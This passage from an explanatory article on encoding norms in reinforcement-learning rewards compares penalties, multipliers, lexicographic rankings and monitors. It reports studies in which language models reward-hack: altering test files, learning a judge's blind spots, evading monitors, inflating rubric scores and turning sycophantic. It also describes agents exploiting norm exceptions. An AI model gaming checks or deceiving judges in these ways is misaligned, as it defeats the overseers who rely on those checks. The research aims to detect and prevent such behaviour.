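| LSPC-O | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
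| FISOR | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.01 |

All three methods stayed within the limit on every task, and LexiSafe had the highest average reward. But a strict ranking by average cost first and reward second would put FISOR first and LexiSafe last.

In a driving simulation, a version of LexiSafe for several costs ranked avoiding crashes first, avoiding speeding second and reward third. It met both safety limits and then increased the reward. The researchers compared it with a weighted sum, but none of the crash weights they tried, from 10 to 5,000, gave a satisfactory policy. They kept the speeding weight at 1, while LexiSafe could adjust its multipliers during training. The comparison is good evidence that weights are hard to choose, but it doesn't separate the benefit of ranking from the benefit of adjusting weights automatically.

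### Tiny risks

Under a strict ranking, even the smallest difference in expected violations outweighs any amount of task reward. Outside simple examples, almost every pair of plans differs slightly in the risk of a violation. Even a robot that stays home might roll onto a neighbour's lawn if its brakes fail. The task would therefore hardly ever influence the robot's choice, and the robot would spend its time looking for the plan with the lowest risk.

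Shakerinava and colleagues recommend lexicographic objectives only for goals that cannot be traded off, and they acknowledge that such goals may be uncommon. One use they suggest is keeping an AI system inside a sandbox, a closed environment it should not escape. A strict priority is more reasonable there than for a lawn because the stakes are higher, but the objection still applies, since almost any useful work might carry some tiny chance of escape.

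Slack is the simplest reply. With the 1% risk, any δ from 0.01 up to but not including 1 lets the robot take the road again but not cross the lawn. But slack is relative to the best plan available, so removing plans the robot would not have chosen can change its choice. With δ = 2, the robot crosses the lawn, since one violation is within 2 of zero. If it can no longer take the road or stay home, the lawn becomes the best plan, the courtyard is within 2 of it, and the robot switches to the courtyard. Slack can also vanish when it is most useful. Skalse and colleagues suggest setting the tolerance as a proportion of the best Q-value, but if the best plan has no expected violations, any proportion of it is zero. Alcaraz's alternative, a percentage of the gap between the best and worst actions, avoids this, but adding one terrible option makes the agent more tolerant.

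A fixed threshold does not depend on the other plans. Neufeld's ranked agents compare min(Q_V, C) instead of Q_V, so all plans at or above the threshold C count as equally compliant. Neufeld set C to 0, which changes nothing because Q_V is never positive. With C = −0.05, staying home and taking the road tie despite the road's 1% risk, so the robot takes the road. The designer again has to pick a number, as with a violation budget. But if no plan meets the threshold, the agent still chooses the one with the fewest expected violations, whereas a budget of zero would leave it without an allowed plan. The agent also picks a single plan, so the robot does not use its spare allowance for an occasional trip through the courtyard.

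A designer can also narrow the top-ranked goal to cover only deliberate lawn crossings, and use an ordinary penalty for accidents. With a penalty of 50, a 1% risk of an accident lowers the value of the road from 10 to 9.5, so the robot keeps delivering, but no amount of reward would make it choose the lawn. For many norms this is the most attractive option, because it bans deliberate violations absolutely and lets the robot weigh small risks sensibly. However, the compliance judge must be able to tell accidents from choices, and if accidents increase the robot's total reward, it has an incentive to learn to have more of them.

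## Loopholes and errors in judging compliance

The delivery robot's violation counts have so far been correct. In practice, a compliance judge supplies them, and they can mislead for two reasons. The judge may miss a violation of a sensible norm, which a better judge would catch. Or the norm may permit something its author meant to prevent, and a better judge can't fix that because the judge is already applying the norm exactly as written.

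### When the judge misses violations

Suppose the judge misses each violation with probability q, independently of the others. Under a penalty, a violation then costs the robot (1 − q)λ on average, so the robot stays on the road as long as

(1 − q)λ > 4.67

With λ = 5, violating starts to pay when q exceeds about 0.07. With λ = 10, it starts to pay at about 0.53.

Under a multiplier, a detected violation multiplies the reward by m, and a missed one leaves it unchanged. If q is the probability of missing a violation, the average factor is q + (1 − q)m. The lawn yields a higher average reward than the road when this factor exceeds 0.714, which for m = 0.5 means q must exceed about 0.43.

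| Method | Robot leaves the road when q exceeds | What it does instead |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty, λ = 5 | 0.07 | Courtyard |
| Penalty, λ = 10 | 0.53 | Courtyard |
| Penalty, λ = 50 | 0.91 | Courtyard |
| Multiplier, m = 0.5 | 0.43 | Lawn, then courtyard above 0.53 |
| Multiplier, m = 0 | 0.71 | Lawn, then courtyard above 0.76 |
| Dismissal after a detected violation, γ = 0.9 | 0.95 | Courtyard |

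Whether a penalty or a multiplier works better when the judge misses violations therefore depends on the settings. But a designer can always raise the penalty λ, while the multiplier m cannot go below zero. If the judge misses 80% of violations, any λ above 23.4 keeps the robot on the road, but no multiplier does. If the judge also raises false alarms, a large λ can keep the robot at home, just as accidents did.

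A lexicographic robot compares expected detected violations, which are 0 for the road and 3(1 − q) for the courtyard. It stays on the road for any q below 1, even if the judge catches only one violation in a million. At q = 1 every plan ties at zero, and the robot goes through the courtyard every day. This can easily happen if the judge cannot observe one area. If its camera covers the lawn but not the courtyard, the robot commits three violations a day even under the strictest possible ranking.

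Very rare detection can have the same effect, because the robot has to learn from experience. If the judge catches one violation in a thousand, a robot that makes 100 courtyard trips in training has a 74% chance of never being caught.

A constraint limits only the violations that the judge measures. With a budget of one violation a day and q = 0.5, the robot can commit two a day and stay within budget, because the judge records only one. It therefore goes through the courtyard two days in three and earns 19.33 on average. Once q reaches two-thirds, the robot can use the courtyard every day without exceeding its budget.

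When a shield misses a violation, the robot receives the full task reward and no signal that it violated a norm. Suppose a shield misses a forbidden proposal with probability q = 0.1 and substitutes the road whenever it catches one. Proposing the lawn then earns 14 one day in ten and 10 on the other days. The average of 10.4 is more than the 10 earned by proposing the road, so the robot proposes the lawn every morning. Deducting 1 for every blocked proposal lowers the average to 9.5 and removes the incentive, but this works only while q is below 0.2.

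### Errors that an agent can learn

Missed violations are easier to handle when they are independent of one another. Al Nahian and colleagues' judge gave different verdicts depending on how an action was worded, and an agent that controls the wording can exploit such a mistake every time.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, compared random errors in judging with the errors real judges make. Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting flaws in how a designer specified it. The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems whose grading had a flaw that let the model pass without solving them. The model lost reward when a judge flagged its answer as cheating. Some judges were real classifiers or language models. Others were artificial and gave the correct verdict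 except in a fixed share of cases, chosen at random.

The artificial judges with 70% and 90% accuracy worked as well as or better than real judges of equal or higher accuracy. With the 90% judge, cheating earned 0.8 on average and an honest attempt about 1.25, even though the model solved only about 35% of the problems. The real judges' mistakes followed patterns, and the model learned them. In the robot's terms, q started low and rose during training, so a judge's accuracy before training is a poor predictor of how it will perform.

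This complicates the obvious remedy of raising λ. Wong and colleagues found that judges that intervened often or imposed heavy penalties could suppress cheating, but also made the model more likely to learn to evade them. Adding easier problems to the training reduced cheating, as one would expect if honest attempts then earned more reward.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a flaw in the judge's scoring to measure how long a model takes to find it. They added 0.5 to the score whenever an answer had an irrelevant feature, such as particular words or self-praise. In six of eight settings the model found the bonus, after 68 to 478 training steps. It tended to find features sooner if they already accompanied good answers early in training. On HealthBench, a medical test, a model scored 42.8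 before training, 47.4 after training on medical questions without a planted flaw, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise.

### What a product protects against

When two scores lie between 0 and 1, their product cannot exceed the smaller one. For example, if an answer scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.1 for compliance, the product is 0.06.

| Change | Product | Equal sum |
|---|---|---|
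| None | 0.06 | 0.35 |
| Inflate helpfulness to 1 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Fool the compliance judge into giving 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Inflating helpfulness alone gains 0.04 under the product and 0.20 under the sum. But fooling the compliance judge gains 0.54 under the product, compared with 0.45 under the sum, because the product gives the full task reward when the compliance score is perfect. Yuan and colleagues say their product gives a high reward only to answers that are both helpful and safe, but this is true only if the judges are right.

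With m = 0.5, the robot gets 3 for the courtyard if the judge detects all three violations and 24 if the robot hides them, a gain of 21. If the job's reward were ten times as large, hiding them would gain 210. A multiplier therefore gives the agent the strongest incentive to deceive the judge on the most valuable jobs. Under a penalty, hiding three violations gains 3λ regardless of the job's value.

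A sum can also lead a model to neglect one component, as it did in the short-answer experiments. *MO-GRPO* (2025) reports the same problem and proposes reweighting the summed rewards according to their variance. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of failed training runs, describes a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Once a model starts to exploit a reward with several goals, Verma advises gating that reward on correctness.

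### Adding a second judge

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, tested both multiplying and adding two scores. One was a score of 1 or 0 from an automatic test. The other came from a discriminator, a model that estimates the probability that an answer came from a set of demonstrations rather than from the model in training. In one task, the model in training had to solve an arithmetic puzzle in code, but it could also pass by altering the test file.

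When the researchers trained the model to pass the test, without the discriminator, it altered the test in more than 96% of cases. When they trained it on the product of the two scores, it altered the test in 1% of cases, and the share of puzzles it really solved rose from 20% to 60%. The product also did much better than the sum on this task.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the discriminator scores honest answers 0.5 and answers that alter the tests 0, and the model can solve 20% of the puzzles. Under the sum, honest attempts earn 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 on average and cheating earns 1 + 0 = 1. Under the product, honest attempts earn 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 on average and cheating earns 1 × 0 = 0. The model gains from cheating under the product only if the same answer fools both judges.

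It was also hard to fool the discriminator for long, because Damani and colleagues kept retraining it on the model's latest answers. Cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell back. They suggest that once a trick became common, the discriminator learned to recognise it. In a second task, fixing bugs, the sum and the product gave similar results, since the discriminator's score already encouraged the small edits that people make. The researchers caution that their method will not always prevent reward hacking. It needs demonstrations of mostly good behaviour, though it worked here even when 10% of the demonstrations contained cheating.

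In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a judge, the Auditor, against a language model, the Hacker, that searched for answers that earned undeserved high rewards. The Auditor learned to recognise these answers from the reward model's internal activity. The researchers multiplied the task reward by the square or cube of the Auditor's confidence that an answer was genuine. Among high-reward answers, the Auditor's confidence averaged 0.89 for genuine ones and 0.21 for exploits. Squaring these averages gives about 0.79 and 0.04, so the exponent reduces the reward for exploits far more than for genuine answers.

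The Auditor wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of genuine answers and missed 5% to 9% of exploits. Even so, genuine answers kept 79% to 82% of their reward, while exploits kept only 5% to 7%. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming means exploiting the tests in programming tasks.

| Training | Sycophancy | Gaming |
|---|---|---|
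| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reward | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Reward multiplied by the Auditor's score | 36.4% | 18.4% |

The multiplier prevented nearly all of the added sycophancy, but gaming was still almost five times as common as before training. Higher exponents reduced exploits further but also began to suppress genuine answers.

In a side experiment, Beigi and colleagues trained the Hacker on the product itself. Its yield of verified exploits was 0.44, compared with 0.63 for a weighted sum. They explain that genuinely good answers also score highly on the product, so the Hacker drifted towards writing those instead.

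*IR³* (2026) tries to separate the exploitable part of a learned reward from the sound part. The designer can then drop the exploitable part, subtract it as a penalty, or constrain it with a Lagrange multiplier, but all three options depend on finding it first.

### Long checklists

When a task has no single correct answer, developers often give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria written for each prompt. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge considers satisfied, so it is a sum with many small terms.

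Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way on medical questions and periodically had a stronger judge grade its answers. Scores from both the training judge and the stronger judge rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then fell, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

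To counter this, Yang and colleagues ignore a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no trick earns a reward every time. This raised the stronger judge's average score late in training by up to 7 points. The decline slowed, but the score on science questions still fell by 16 to 18 points. Near-duplicate criteria weaken the remedy. If a rubric states the same requirement three times and each copy has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out together only 12.5% of the time. They therefore also tried dropping similar criteria as a block, which improved the results further.

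Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated mistakes by the judge from faults in the rubric. To measure the judge's mistakes, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and counted how many a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected.

| Training judge | Rejected credits, medicine | Rejected credits, science |
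|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21% throughout | 19–28% throughout |

A better judge helped, but the rubric was also flawed. The panel compared the model's medical answers from before and after training with the strong judge. It preferred the new answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the old answers on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. The new answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

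About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this is part of the explanation, since listing what a good answer should include is easier than listing every way it can go wrong. Their evidence is correlational, but the panel's reversal shows that even careful judges can reward worse answers if they follow an incomplete rubric.

### Norm avoidance

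Norms with exceptions have a similar weakness. Suppose the lawn is off limits unless something blocks the road. The robot pushes a bin into the road, which lowers its reward by 1, and then crosses the lawn for 14. It earns 13, and the judge correctly finds no violation because the exception now applies. A penalty therefore subtracts nothing, and a multiplier does not reduce the reward. The plan also stays within a violation budget of zero, a shield permits it, and a lexicographic robot prefers (0, 13) to (0, 10).

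An agent can formally adhere to a norm but exploit a loophole to get round its purpose, which Alcaraz calls norm avoidance. In one example, the vegan norm forbids Pac-Man from eating ghosts, but it may eat an orange ghost next to it in self-defence. Eating ghosts earns points, so Pac-Man does best by seeking out orange ghosts and eating them under the self-defence exception.

People also evade norms. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, some people adopted dogs partly because dog owners were allowed to go outside. Walking a dog adopted for other reasons is fine, so the same act can be innocent or evasive depending on why the exception applies.

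In the terms of the formal definition, the speeding ambulance is "non-compliant" with a norm that an exception has "defeated". Non-compliance with a defeated norm is norm avoidance unless the agent has an excuse. Alcaraz lists two conditions:

- Something outside the agent's control defeated the norm, and the agent has no compliant way to reach its goal.
- The agent defeated the norm on a fully compliant path to one of its goals, and no compliant path would have left the norm in force.

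Read literally, the definition requires both conditions. But the thesis treats some conduct that meets only one of them as correct, so one excuse is presumably enough.

Applying this requires a test of whether the agent caused the exception. The agent learns an extra Q-function that predicts whether a norm will be defeated. The agent is responsible for the defeat if another available action would have made it less likely. The Q-function predicts only whether a defeat occurs, not how long it lasts. Otherwise, an agent that took a longer route after the norm was defeated would look more responsible simply because the exception lasted more steps.

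### Lex, Lex-C and Lex-O

Alcaraz proposes three lexicographic rankings that discourage norm avoidance.

| Priority | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewest violations | Fewest violations | Fewest violations |
| 2 | Least non-compliance with norms the agent defeated | Same as Lex | Same as Lex, unless the agent defeated the norm while pursuing a legitimate goal |
| 3 | Most task reward | Most goals reached | Most goals reached |
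| 4 | – | Least non-compliance of any kind | Least non-compliance of any kind |
| 5 | – | Most task reward | Most task reward |

All three keep the delivery robot from using the bin to excuse crossing the lawn. If the robot pushes the bin into the road, it is responsible for the exception, so crossing the lawn counts against it at the second priority, which ranks above any task reward.

The rankings differ on harder cases. The thesis compares them with an agent that simply maximises reward, in six small environments without randomness.

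| Case | Desired behaviour | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An obstacle blocks a car's road and there is no detour | Use the pavement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An obstacle blocks the road but there is a detour | Take the detour | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A home could use too little shared energy so that it may buy more from the national grid | Use the right amount | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
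| The home uses less so that it can share with its neighbours | Share, then buy | No | No | No | Yes |
| A tram could leave late so that it may speed | Leave on time | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A tram waits at a busy stop to pick up more passengers | Wait, then keep to the speed limit | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total correct | | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

When the car could take a detour around an obstacle, Lex wrongly has it drive on the pavement. The car did not cause the obstacle, so Lex counts nothing against driving on the pavement, which earns more reward than the detour. Lex-C corrects this by choosing the more compliant of two ways to reach the same goal. Lex-C still stops the generous home from buying energy, because the home itself triggered the exception that allows the purchase. Lex-O permits the purchase because it treats helping the neighbours as a legitimate reason to trigger the exception.

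The six cases come from the same distinctions as the definition of norm avoidance, so they test the definitions rather than learning in realistic conditions. Lex-C and Lex-O also need a list of the agent's goals, and whoever writes the list decides which excuses count. None of the three covers cooperation between agents. If a second robot pushes the bin into the road, the first is not responsible and may cross the lawn, and it can do the same for the second robot the next day.

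### Can a better formula repair a bad norm?

All five basic methods use the same two inputs, the task reward and the judge's verdict. Under the norm as written, the road gives the robot a reward of 10 and the bin trick gives 13, both with no violations. Any formula that ranks options by reward when compliance is equal must therefore rank the trick above the road. The designer needs that rule, because it also makes the robot take the road instead of staying at home.

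The designer could cap the task reward at 10, so that the road and the trick earn the same reward. But the designer would need to know how much the robot can earn without cheating, and the robot would ignore any legitimate way to earn more than 10.

Lex-O can tell the two plans apart only because it also records who caused the exception and which goals the agent was pursuing. This amounts to rewriting the norm as "stay off the lawn unless something other than you has blocked the road". Once the judge applies that version, the trick counts as one violation, and an ordinary penalty of 5 reduces its value to 8, which is enough to keep the robot on the road. With the norm rewritten, the choice of formula hardly matters in this example.

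Alcaraz thinks the generous home should share its energy and then buy more, but accepts that someone who disagrees could use Lex-C instead, which would then be right in all six cases. The disagreement is about what the norm is for, and someone has to settle that before any ranking can be correct.

A designer who cannot state a norm's purpose may still be able to show it through examples. In the bug-fixing task, the model trained only on tests often rewrote whole functions, despite instructions not to. With the discriminator's score as a multiplier, accuracy rose from 50% to 65% and the edits stayed about as small as those in the human examples. The examples showed a preference for small edits that the tests did not measure. Examples can also show a norm's purpose, provided that the people in them respect that purpose and don't exploit the norm's exceptions.
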